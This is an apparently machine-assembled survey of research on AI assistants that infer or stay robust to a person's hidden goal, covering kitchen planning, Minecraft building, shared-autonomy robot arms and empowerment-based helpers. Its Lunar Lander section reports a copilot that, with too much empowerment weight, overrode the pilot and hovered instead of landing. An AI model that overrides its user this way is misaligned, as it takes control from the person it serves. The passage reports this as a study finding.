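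To make these updates, the assistant needs a model of the person's policy. Fern and colleagues initially assume that people usually choose actions that serve their goals well. The probability that someone with goal g takes action a in state s is proportional to e^(K × Q(a, s, g)), where Q is the action's value to a person working alone and a larger K means fewer mistakes. The assistant can then adjust these probabilities as it watches a particular person over several tasks.

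The assistant chooses its actions with QMDP, which averages each action's Q-values over the goals. In the tiger problem, QMDP can leave an agent standing in front of the doors forever. Waiting is less of a problem here because the person takes a turn whenever the assistant passes, which usually moves the work forward and reveals more about the goal. Fern and colleagues expect the person's first few actions to reveal the goal in many tasks, so the assistant seldom has to act just to gain information.

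In the earlier kitchen example, when soup has a 9% probability, pouring the stock over the rice has an average value of about 74 and waiting has about 81, so the helper waits. Comparing averages separates shared work from reward-dependent choices without a special rule, as long as the probabilities are about right.

Fern and colleagues also use an estimate that takes less computation, called a rollout. It simulates the assistant taking one action and the person then finishing the task alone.

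### Fetching the ingredients and leaving the pouring

The simulated kitchen has eight recipes and two shelves, each with three ingredients. Each recipe is a partially ordered plan like NOAH's, in which the cook can fetch the ingredients in any order but must mix them before heating. The shelves have doors, and only one door can be open at a time.

The assistant can open doors, fetch ingredients, and mix, heat or bake what is in the bowl. Fern and colleagues don't let it pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody can undo that. Pouring is a reward-dependent choice, and the designers postponed it by hand. They were less strict about mixing and heating, which the assistant can do even though no action on the list reverses them.

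Twelve computer science students tested the kitchen and a simpler game, in which they crossed a grid of rooms while the assistant tried to open the right doors. The table compares the two ways of scoring the assistant's actions. The number of actions without help is what a perfect player would need, so the assistant probably saves real people more actions.

| Game | Scoring method | Actions without help | Person's actions with help | Average saving |
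|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Q-values | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors | Rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen | Q-values | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | Rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

In the kitchen, the assistant that used Q-values tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others. The rollout assistant acted earlier and saved people more work. Fern and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a rollout treats each action as the assistant's last, so the person has to do any step it skips. Q-values assume the assistant can catch up once the recipe is known. Searching further ahead made no significant difference in simulated kitchen tests and took up to about 75 times as long.

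Fern and colleagues report only the total savings, so it's unclear how much of the help came from shared steps. Fetching an ingredient early is fairly safe if several recipes use it, but it's a guess if only one does. They don't count either kind of action or say how often the assistant fetched the wrong ingredient. A wrong ingredient could stay on the table, but only the person could put it back on the shelf. Fern and colleagues also didn't test an assistant that did only the steps common to all the remaining recipes, which would be a natural comparison.

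### Hard puzzles and harmless offers

Fern and colleagues use shortcuts because the exact problem is very hard. They prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected score in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with problem size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. For POMDPs in general, removing chance from the environment makes the same question only NP-complete, but this doesn't help in a hidden-goal MDP because the person can still behave unpredictably.

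The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In a small version, the person sets one switch at random and the assistant then sets another. The hidden goal is either to have at least one switch on or to have at least one off. The assistant can satisfy both goals by setting its switch opposite to the person's. No rule always works if there is a third possible goal, that the assistant's switch is on. When the person turns the first switch on, the second goal requires the assistant's switch to be off and the third requires it to be on. With many switches and goals, deciding whether such a rule exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

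The person's moves in this puzzle give no information about the goal, so the assistant needs one policy that succeeds under every candidate reward. Finding a fully reward-robust policy can therefore be as hard as the general problem. Fern and colleagues don't expect real tasks to be much like this puzzle, because people's actions usually reveal something about their goals.

They also define a more restricted model, the helper-action MDP. For each action the person can take, the assistant has a matching action that makes it easier, such as opening a door the person might walk through. The person is competent, always accepts help that suits their goal, and can ignore other help without penalty. Each accepted offer earns one point.

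The exact problem is still PSPACE-complete if the environment involves chance, but a simple rule now works well. The assistant lists the goals consistent with everything the person has done. It then makes the offer that suits the most probable group of these goals, judged by their initial probabilities.

Each refusal rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals with at least half of it, the refusal eliminates those goals. If the offer suited goals with less than half, the person's own action did too, because the assistant had picked the offer with the largest share, and only the goals that suit the person's action survive. With eight equally likely goals, the person can refuse at most three offers. In general, the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal probabilities, which measures how uncertain the assistant was at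 the start.

An offer that suits every remaining goal always has the largest possible share, so this rule favours steps the goals have in common. The assistant has no reason to postpone anything, though, because a wrong offer does no harm. In the door game, the assistant never passed. Opening a door at random would have saved 25% of the person's actions, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

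*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) describes helping with the most likely goals and helping with many goals as two different strategies. The rule for helper actions combines them by adding up the probabilities of all the goals that an offer suits, so an offer that suits three unlikely goals can have a higher total than one that suits a single likely goal.

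Fern and colleagues also tried the approach on 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions whenever the user went to a different folder. Revising the suggestions and considering all 226 folders, including ones the user had never opened, together reduced the average number of clicks from 1.37 to 1.23. A user can easily ignore a bad folder suggestion, but the person in the kitchen can't ignore what the assistant does, so the guarantee about refusals doesn't apply there.

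### Building a house from a hidden plan

A program can solve a separate MDP for each of the eight recipes, but the Minecraft game in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for that. A person builds a house in a grid 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. Each correct change earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

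A neural network predicts which of ten block types, including air, belongs at each of the grid's 1,100 positions. These separate predictions are enough to estimate the value of the next change because the score is a sum over blocks. They can't directly represent that two walls will match, but the network can revise its prediction for one wall after the person starts building the other.

The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the game will go from the current position. The assistant combines these predictions in a tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each simulation works as follows:

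1. The program picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have scored well in earlier simulations and actions that the network suggests.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out what the grid would look like.
3. It estimates the points for both actions by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it hasn't tried before, where it uses the network's estimate of the rest of the game.
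5. It uses the result to update the values of the actions that led there.

The network makes new predictions about the house after each simulated action by the person, so the search can allow for the assistant learning more later without assuming that it will know everything after one step. In training, a reward 20 steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, so the assistant has little reason to wait long for a clue.

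The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that learns from the score without an explicit search. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO version built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27%, and the simulated person's actions fell from 200 to 158. Switching off AssistanceZero's search after training made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from training with it. In a separate test, an assistant without memory contributed nothing, while one that could remember earlier steps built about 25% of the house.

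### Simulated builders and real ones

The assistant practises with a simulated person, so it can learn to expect the wrong behaviour if the simulation is poor. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The researchers then compared eight models of human players.

Two models trained only to score well predicted people's actions badly and built too fast, finishing at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. A model that imitated the recordings predicted actions best but finished only 41% in that time. The researchers chose a compromise called piKL, which uses the imitation model to guide a search for good moves. It predicted actions almost as well as the imitation model and finished 75% of the house.

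They used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One learned to predict the next action of a person building alone, much as autocomplete does, and acted when it was confident. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate the human helper in the recordings.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
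| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero trained for about eight million simulated steps. So the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would do with much more data.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, starting with a practice round. In the other four rounds, they built alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. Everyone had already built the house once, so they knew what they wanted in unusual detail.

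The researchers designed the game so that some kinds of help, such as digging a foundation, need very little knowledge of the goal. The assistant waits for the person to dig an outline and then clears the inside, which is useful whatever the walls and roof will look like. When it continues a roof that the person has started, it guesses from the pattern so far. Final decorations require more specific information.

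The assistant once guessed wrong and built the stone walls a block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. Participants said they were impressed by how it learned from corrections like this.

A wrong block loses a point, but removing it earns the point back, and blocks are unlimited, so a corrected mistake only wastes time. The assistant can therefore reasonably place a block once it is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas a kitchen assistant that was allowed to pour would need to be much surer.

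*AssistanceZero* doesn't report how many blocks were wrong, how many corrections people made, or how much the assistant built before it had a good idea of the house. These figures can't be worked out from the share of the house the assistant built, which evidently subtracts wrong blocks from right ones, since some of the failed PPO assistants had negative shares. We can't tell from either the kitchen or the Minecraft experiments whether doing the shared work first was better than making early guesses and correcting them.

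### Learning to help over many rounds

There is no proof that either system's assistant will do well in the game where its designers tested it, except for the helper-action results that cover the doors and folders. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove a guarantee for a different setting, in which a human and an assistant learn to work together over T rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

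They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (the total reward the two actually received)

Here α is the fraction of the best total that the pair is trying to match. Their efficient algorithms work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair of policies would earn 1 in every round, the learning pair's average reward eventually reaches at least about 0.63. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

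Even a small game with ten preferences and ten actions for each player has 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to check one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking them all by using diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each human action, and adding another useful response helps less when the list already serves most preferences well.

The human and the assistant also have to settle on the same policies without a central planner. The human's algorithm works out a good joint plan from past preferences and follows the human's half, changing plans rarely enough for the assistant to catch up. Total regret over T rounds grows as about T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, total regret grows as about √T,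 and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

The model leaves out most of what made the kitchen difficult. Each round is self-contained, so there are no half-made dishes and no early mistakes that limit later choices. The assistant always acts after the human, so it never has to act without evidence. It also learns the reward at the end of every round, while the human has to follow a learning algorithm unlike the way most people cook. The running time grows polynomially with the number of preferences, which is practical for ten recipes but not for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

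Preferences can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the assistant's actions can't affect them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. In a kitchen, a friend who had planned on soup might see the rice on the counter and decide to make risotto. In informal tests, Fern and colleagues saw people change their goals partway through. They explain in the 2006 version of their paper that they assigned goals to participants to prevent this.

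## A robot arm that moves toward several objects at once

In the simulated kitchen and in Minecraft, the assistant and the person act separately. In shared autonomy, a person and an assisting program control one machine together, such as a robot arm that the person steers with a joystick. Researchers develop it largely for people with motor impairments, who may want an arm to pick up a cup or feed them. A joystick usually moves in fewer directions than the arm does, so without help, steering is tedious and some tasks are impossible.

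The program doesn't know which object the person is reaching for. Many systems therefore predict the likeliest object first and then help with that one, an approach that goes by the name of predict-then-act. A common version blends two commands:

motion = α × (the program's command) + (1 − α) × (the person's command)

The weight α grows with the program's confidence in its prediction. On a crowded table, that confidence may stay low until the hand has almost arrived, when the program can do little to help.

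Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, have the program help with every candidate object at the same time. They model the task as a POMDP in which the hidden part is the person's goal g. From each push on the joystick, the program updates the probability b(g) of every goal by Bayes' rule. With the hand at position x, it then picks the movement a with the highest

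Q(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) × Q_g(x, a)

Here Q_g(x, a) is the movement's Q-value for goal g. This average is QMDP, which Fern and colleagues also used in their kitchen domain. It is also called hindsight optimisation, because the program computes each Q-value as if g were already known to be the goal.

### Four moves up and then a tie

Suppose the hand is at (0,0) on a grid, with one object at (−3,4) and another at (3,4). The person is equally likely to want either. Each step gives a reward of −1, whether the hand moves one square or stays where it is.

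| Hand at | Move | Left object | Right object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Up | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| (0,0) | Left | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| (0,0) | Right | −9 | −7 | −8 |
| (0,0) | Stay | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| (0,4) | Left | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| (0,4) | Right | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| (0,4) | Stay | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Moving up is optimal for both objects, so it meets even the strictest standard for a reward-robust action, as do the next three moves up. At (0,4) the arm has finished the part of the path that both objects share. Staying, moving left and moving right all score −4 there, so the choice depends on the person's next input. If a nudge to the left raises the probability that the left object is the goal to just 51%, moving left scores −3.98, which is better than staying.

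The real arm responds less abruptly. When its hand is between two objects, the program pushes it toward the more likely one with a strength proportional to the difference between their probabilities. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the program pushes with a fifth of its full strength.

A predict-then-act program that waited until it was 80% sure which object the person wanted would leave the person to steer all four shared moves. It might also learn nothing from watching those moves, because pushing up makes equal sense for both objects.

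The formula averages over the candidates, so it doesn't require a movement to be good for every one. If a third, equally likely object is at (0,−4), moving up scores about −6.7 and staying scores −7, so the hand moves away from the third object. It continues up to (0,4), which leaves that object eight steps away instead of four. The formula usually chooses reward-robust movements, but only because their averages tend to be high.

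The grid also understates the distance that the shared moves add for an arm that can move diagonally. Each object is 5 units from the start in a straight line, but going up and then across takes 7. The shared moves still bring the hand closer to both objects, so they are useful while the program has no information about the person's goal, but the path is shorter if the person makes their goal clear early.

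In one recorded grasp, the program also waited to turn the hand to fit an object until that object was much more probable than the others. The program doesn't have to learn everything about the grasp from the person. For example, a ball had 16 acceptable grasps, and the program values the ball by whichever grasp is easiest to reach from where the hand is.

### Waiting for a push on the joystick

Because QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will end after the next step, it never moves the hand just to find out what the person wants. Suppose the arm at (0,4) could beep to ask "left or right?", and that this took one step. Beeping would score −4, one step for the question and three to reach the object. Staying also scores −4, because the calculation assumes that the answer will come anyway. If beeping had any extra cost, the program would never do it. With nobody touching the joystick, the hand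 could stay at (0,4) indefinitely. (The version that Javdani and colleagues tested also penalises movements that depart from the person's command, which breaks the tie in favour of staying.)

Javdani and colleagues expect this weakness to matter little because, as in the simulated kitchen, the person keeps providing input. They add that people tend to get frustrated when a program keeps treating them as a source of answers, and that gathering information actively might require the program to push against the person. A robot working alone in a house would need another way to choose between goals.

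For the experiments, they simplified the calculation further by assuming that the person would stop steering and let the robot finish. Together, the two assumptions are odd, because they imply that the person reveals the goal at the next step and then gives no more input. But they make Q_g easy to compute, and the program needs a model of the person's steering only to estimate the goal probabilities.

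The program calculates those probabilities from the joystick input alone. If it also counted the hand's movement as evidence, its own pushes toward a cup would raise its estimate of the probability that the person wanted that cup.

### Faster grasps and mixed reviews

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a predict-then-blend program. Ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a glass, using one joystick to move the robot's hand horizontally and another to move it up and down. Each person picked up each object once with each program, and half of them used the predict-then-blend program first.

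People grasped the objects significantly faster with the multi-goal program (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021). The advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with blending. Part of that pattern is expected, because a trial that went badly by chance with blending would show a large difference however the multi-goal program performed.

The participants didn't like the multi-goal program more, though. Asked whether they would like to use each program, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the multi-goal program 4.1. On a scale where 1 meant preferring blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant preferring the multi-goal program, the average was 2.9. Neither result is statistically significant with ten people, but Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer the multi-goal program. One participant, who recognised that it was faster, wrote,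 "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

The recorded movements show two ways of using the program. One person who preferred it let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when necessary. In all three trials, this person never pushed along one of the axes, because the program always moved the hand toward every object in that direction. The person still chose which object the hand would reach.

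Another person, who preferred blending, often pushed against the program, and sometimes even against the help it would have given if it had known the goal. Better goal prediction wouldn't have resolved that disagreement, which was about how to reach the object. The person still finished faster than with blending.

The study doesn't isolate the benefit of helping with several goals. The blending program based its confidence on the distance to the nearest grasp. That confidence was zero at the starting position, so the program gave no help there. A blending program that began to help earlier might have closed some of the gap in speed, but users might also have liked it less.

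*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018) extends the work to teams in which the person and the robot act separately. The multi-goal method again reached goals faster and with less input than predict-then-act methods. It also reduced the time people spent idle and the number of collisions between person and robot.

### Control when the goal is already known

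Other studies have found a similar preference for control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes one in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation took significantly less effort, but people who steered manually were more satisfied on average. Javdani and colleagues note that completion times in this study were indistinguishable, so it doesn't quite show that people dislike faster help. In another study, people could adjust how the program blended the commands, and they chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

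Collier and colleagues ran their own experiment with 24 people, who moved a robot arm into position to grasp objects. In one part, the researchers set α to values between 0 and 1 without telling the participants the value. In another, the participants could change α with a dial at any time. More assistance improved performance and reduced people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions change things.

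Uncertainty about the goal can't explain this result, because the program had a single goal and moved the hand straight toward it. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, and at the speed the person chose, unless the hand was almost at the goal. Only the direction could differ from what the person had asked for, and that difference was enough to produce the result.

Collier and colleagues explain the loss with the comparator model from cognitive science, in which people compare the outcome they expected from an action with the outcome they see. They propose the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement as a rough measure that a robot could compute while it works. In the grid example, someone who wants the left object might push the joystick diagonally toward it. If the arm starts by moving straight up, it is 37 degrees off that command, so the shared step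 can feel wrong to the person even if it is efficient for every goal.

### Steering a list of probabilities

In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) offer another explanation for the complaints. They point out that people explore how an assistive program behaves and change their inputs to get what they want, whereas Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Aronson and Short therefore make no assumptions about the person. They treat the arm and the program as one machine and work out what somebody could make it do.

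In their simplest case, the hand moves through open space, and a movement's value for each object is how closely it points toward that object. The program then drives the hand to the average of the objects' positions, weighted by their probabilities. If the left object on the grid has a probability of 60%, the hand settles at (−0.6, 4). The person can move the hand only by changing the probabilities, which Aronson and Short compare to driving a car using only the cruise control.

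The hand can settle only on the line between the two objects. If someone wanted a third object at (0,−2), which wasn't on the program's list, the hand would still go up however hard they pulled the joystick down. The analysis leaves out any direct mixing of the person's command into the movement, so it describes a less responsive system than the 2015 program, which penalized departures from that command. Aronson and Short think the analysis may still help explain why people particularly dislike assistance with no such mixing.

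The program also adapts slowly when people change their minds, because it adds up evidence from every push without limit. Suppose each push to the left triples the odds of the left object. After ten pushes, the odds are 59,049 to 1, and the person has to push right ten times to make them even again.

Aronson and Short suggest shrinking the accumulated evidence by a constant factor at every step. With a factor of 0.8, the evidence for the left object can never exceed five pushes' worth, and four pushes to the right are enough to make the right object more likely, however long the person had been pushing left. They leave user testing to later work. A smaller factor would make the arm respond faster to a change of mind, but also more sensitive to accidental pushes.

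In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a search algorithm that varied both the arrangement of the scene and the person's inputs in simulation until the assistance failed. They applied it to hindsight optimisation and to blending. Some failures confirmed earlier theory, and others surprised them.

The list of candidate objects matters in all of these systems. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) calls the choice of goals to include critical, and proposes a robot that selects the likely goals as the situation changes, instead of starting with a fixed list. (Some researchers avoid the list altogether and have the assistant widen the person's options, an objective called empowerment.)

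### Showing the person the guess

When a movement suits every object, the person watching can't tell which one the program favours. They may keep steering when they could let go, or fail to notice a mistake until the robot's hand is well past the point where the paths to the objects split. Since 2024, two groups have tested ways to make the program's guess visible.

In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues had the robot display the probability it assigned to each goal. In an online survey of 25 people, participants were more likely to let go of the controls when they could see these probabilities. In a test with a real arm, ten participants used fewer inputs with the display and preferred having it.

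The display also changes what the robot can infer from a person's input. If the screen already shows the fork as the robot's best guess and the person wants the fork, they have little reason to keep pushing. Hoegerman and colleagues build this into the belief update by modelling the person as less willing to exert effort when the displayed guess is right than when it is wrong. Continued pushing is therefore evidence against the displayed guess.

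Suppose the display shows the fork at 80% and the spoon at 20%, and the two lie so close together that a push brings the hand equally close to both. The ordinary rule leaves these probabilities unchanged after the push. If the push has size 1 and the model's rationality parameter is also 1, the new rule lowers the fork's probability to about 69%. This inference is sensible if the person is reading the screen, but mistaken if they want the fork and are watching the hand instead.

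Twelve people then tried three kitchen tasks, such as fetching the salt or the pepper and bringing it to a plate. Hoegerman and colleagues compared the new rule with two versions of Javdani's method, one with the display and one without. People gave significantly fewer inputs with the new rule in all three tasks, and rated it higher for control, help, prediction and adaptation. So a program that displays its guess does better if it also accounts for how people respond to the display.

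A screen divides the person's attention, because they have to look away from the arm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use the arm's own movement instead. Their program picks the likeliest goal and chooses the movement with the highest value of

λ × (how clearly the movement indicates that goal) + (how close it brings the hand to the goal)

The formula measures clarity by comparing how likely a person would be to make the movement if they wanted the favoured object and if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. A movement that suits both objects equally scores zero for clarity. The formula therefore favours an early reward-dependent movement over a shared one.

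The grid shows why that can be reasonable. If the program favours the left object, moving left first and then up takes the same seven steps as moving up first, but it lets the person see the guess immediately. If the guess is wrong and the person corrects it after one move, the detour adds two steps. At 90% confidence, the expected detour is a fifth of a step.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 20 people, using two on-screen targets that lay in almost the same direction. They paused each trial halfway and asked whether the robot had understood the person and which target it had inferred.

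| | No legibility (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Trials in which people named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Average rating of the collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible movement, people identified the target about as accurately as a coin toss would. The highest setting made the target slightly clearer than the medium setting did, but it didn't improve the collaboration rating, and some participants found it too assertive.

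Fifteen people also used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their control effort by 27% but took 12% longer, averaging 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. They rated it 8.3 out of 10 for intuitiveness, compared with 5.1. They accepted the slower arm because they could follow what it was doing, whereas people in the 2015 study had leaned toward the slower program because it left them in control.

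The comparison program in these tests also helped with only the most likely goal, so Liu and colleagues don't show that legible movement is better than helping with several goals at once. They also tested only two targets and didn't examine what happens when the program assigns high confidence to the wrong object. The program would then move the arm assertively toward that object and take more of the control as it got closer. It also takes full control if the person lets go of the joystick, which is convenient if they agree with the guess but not if they only wanted to rest their hand.

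## Assistants that widen the person's options instead of inferring the goal

The assistants in the kitchen, in Minecraft and at the joystick all start from a set of goals that the person might have. An assistant can do without that set by increasing the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. (Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own ability to pursue later goals. Here the ability belongs to the person.)

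### Four doors

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors and a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal may mistakenly choose B and open only that door. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C, so the person can take either route. Opening A or D would not add to the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

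Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. Let A be a sequence of T actions by the person and S the state that follows. The empowerment of the present state s is

E(s) = the largest I(A; S | s) over all probability distributions for A

where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

H is entropy, so I is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Empowerment is the most information the person's actions could carry about the state that follows.

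If every action has a predictable result, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in T steps. With all four doors shut, the person can only stay put, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B gives two possible places and 1 bit, and opening C as well gives three places and about 1.6 bits. Opening A and D too leaves it at about 1.6 bits.

Places count toward empowerment only if the person can choose between them. A door to a lift that stops at random on one of eight floors adds no more empowerment than a door to a single room.

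### Trapped among blocks

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. They compared this assistant with programs that infer the goal from the person's moves, using 100 random goals for each starting position.

| Assistant | Success from a corner | Steps | Success from the centre | Steps |
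|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the goal | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, neither of them the goal | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the program sometimes moved a block onto the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the program no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block away, because the block restricts the person. The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the programs that failed most look faster than they were.

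Du and colleagues tested a copilot program with real people in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot fires thrusters to land between two flags. The program receives the pilot's last 20 inputs, but not the position of the flags, and can override the controls. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the program simulates ten random flights from the current position and measures how widely their end points vary. This shortcut can't separate variation the pilot controls from variation due to chance, so it would overrate the random lift.

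Twenty people flew 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. Both copilots earned reward in training for landing at the flags, so the study supports adding empowerment to a task reward but is weaker evidence about empowerment alone.

The better copilot slowed and steadied the lander, although some participants noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. Participants rated their control higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering lander can still go anywhere and landing reduces empowerment.

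### Influence over many steps

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extend the measure to larger problems and longer periods. They write that earlier methods cover only one time step, which isn't quite right, since Du and colleagues' formula already allows T actions. Their own version looks at a state a random number of steps ahead and adds up the information over the whole task:

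E = the expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(the person's action at t; a later state | the state at t)

With γ = 0.9, the later state is about ten steps ahead on average. An assistant can then give up influence now to gain more later. In one test, an assistant that took the most empowering action at every step did far worse than one that planned ahead.

They also measure the information in the person's actual behaviour, rather than the largest possible information, and call the result effective empowerment. Suppose B and C are both open. Someone who uses each half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment, and someone who takes C nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Someone who always takes C has none, because an observer learns nothing from seeing a move that was certain. So an assistant that knew one person's habits perfectly would see no benefit in opening their usual door. The measure makes more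 sense for an assistant that meets people with different goals.

To estimate how much the person's action changed the future, the program learns two scores. One measures how well a later state fits the present state and the actions of both the person and the assistant, and the other leaves out the person's action. The assistant receives the difference between the scores as reward.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, the person's average reward is at least (e/β) × √E, where e is about 2.718, β measures how reliably the person picks good actions, and E is the person's empowerment. More empowerment therefore raises the minimum, though not necessarily the reward itself. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states, so the guarantee depends on a very broad set of candidate rewards even though the assistant never uses one.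 It also assumes that the distant future doesn't depend on the present state, which is false after an action that can't be undone, such as pouring the stock over the rice.

On the block grid, the new method matched the older one with two blocks but learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The table shows the average reward.

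| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. The reward-inference program did no better than a random assistant in two of the three kitchens and much worse in the other, so these results are weak evidence about how empowerment compares with goal inference that works. The experiments also had no human participants.

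### Writing the predictable code

When a coding assistant suggests too much code, it makes a choice that belonged to the programmer, who then has to find and undo it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant to write the predictable text and stop before the programmer has a real decision to make. They want to avoid clarifying questions because these interrupt people, although other coding agents ask them.

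Their method, Empower, needs only examples of finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the following tokens are. (Tokens are the pieces of words and symbols that these models read and write.) It then trains the assistant to produce the next i* tokens, where

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ P(the next i tokens | the program so far) < η

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first four together have a probability of 0.83, and all five have 0.25. In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, which requires a probability above about 0.8, so the assistant would learn to write only the first four.

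A token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy, so predictable text has little empowerment, and the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. Writing it is close to a reward-robust action, since most programs that start this way continue with the same text. But entropy is only an upper limit on empowerment. Whether a variable is called "total" or "count" may be hard to predict and make no difference. A default that suits 95% of programmers may also do real damage to the others, and the rule doesn't account for how much.

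Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with larger language models playing the programmer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Assistant model | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best other training method | Best without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
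| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

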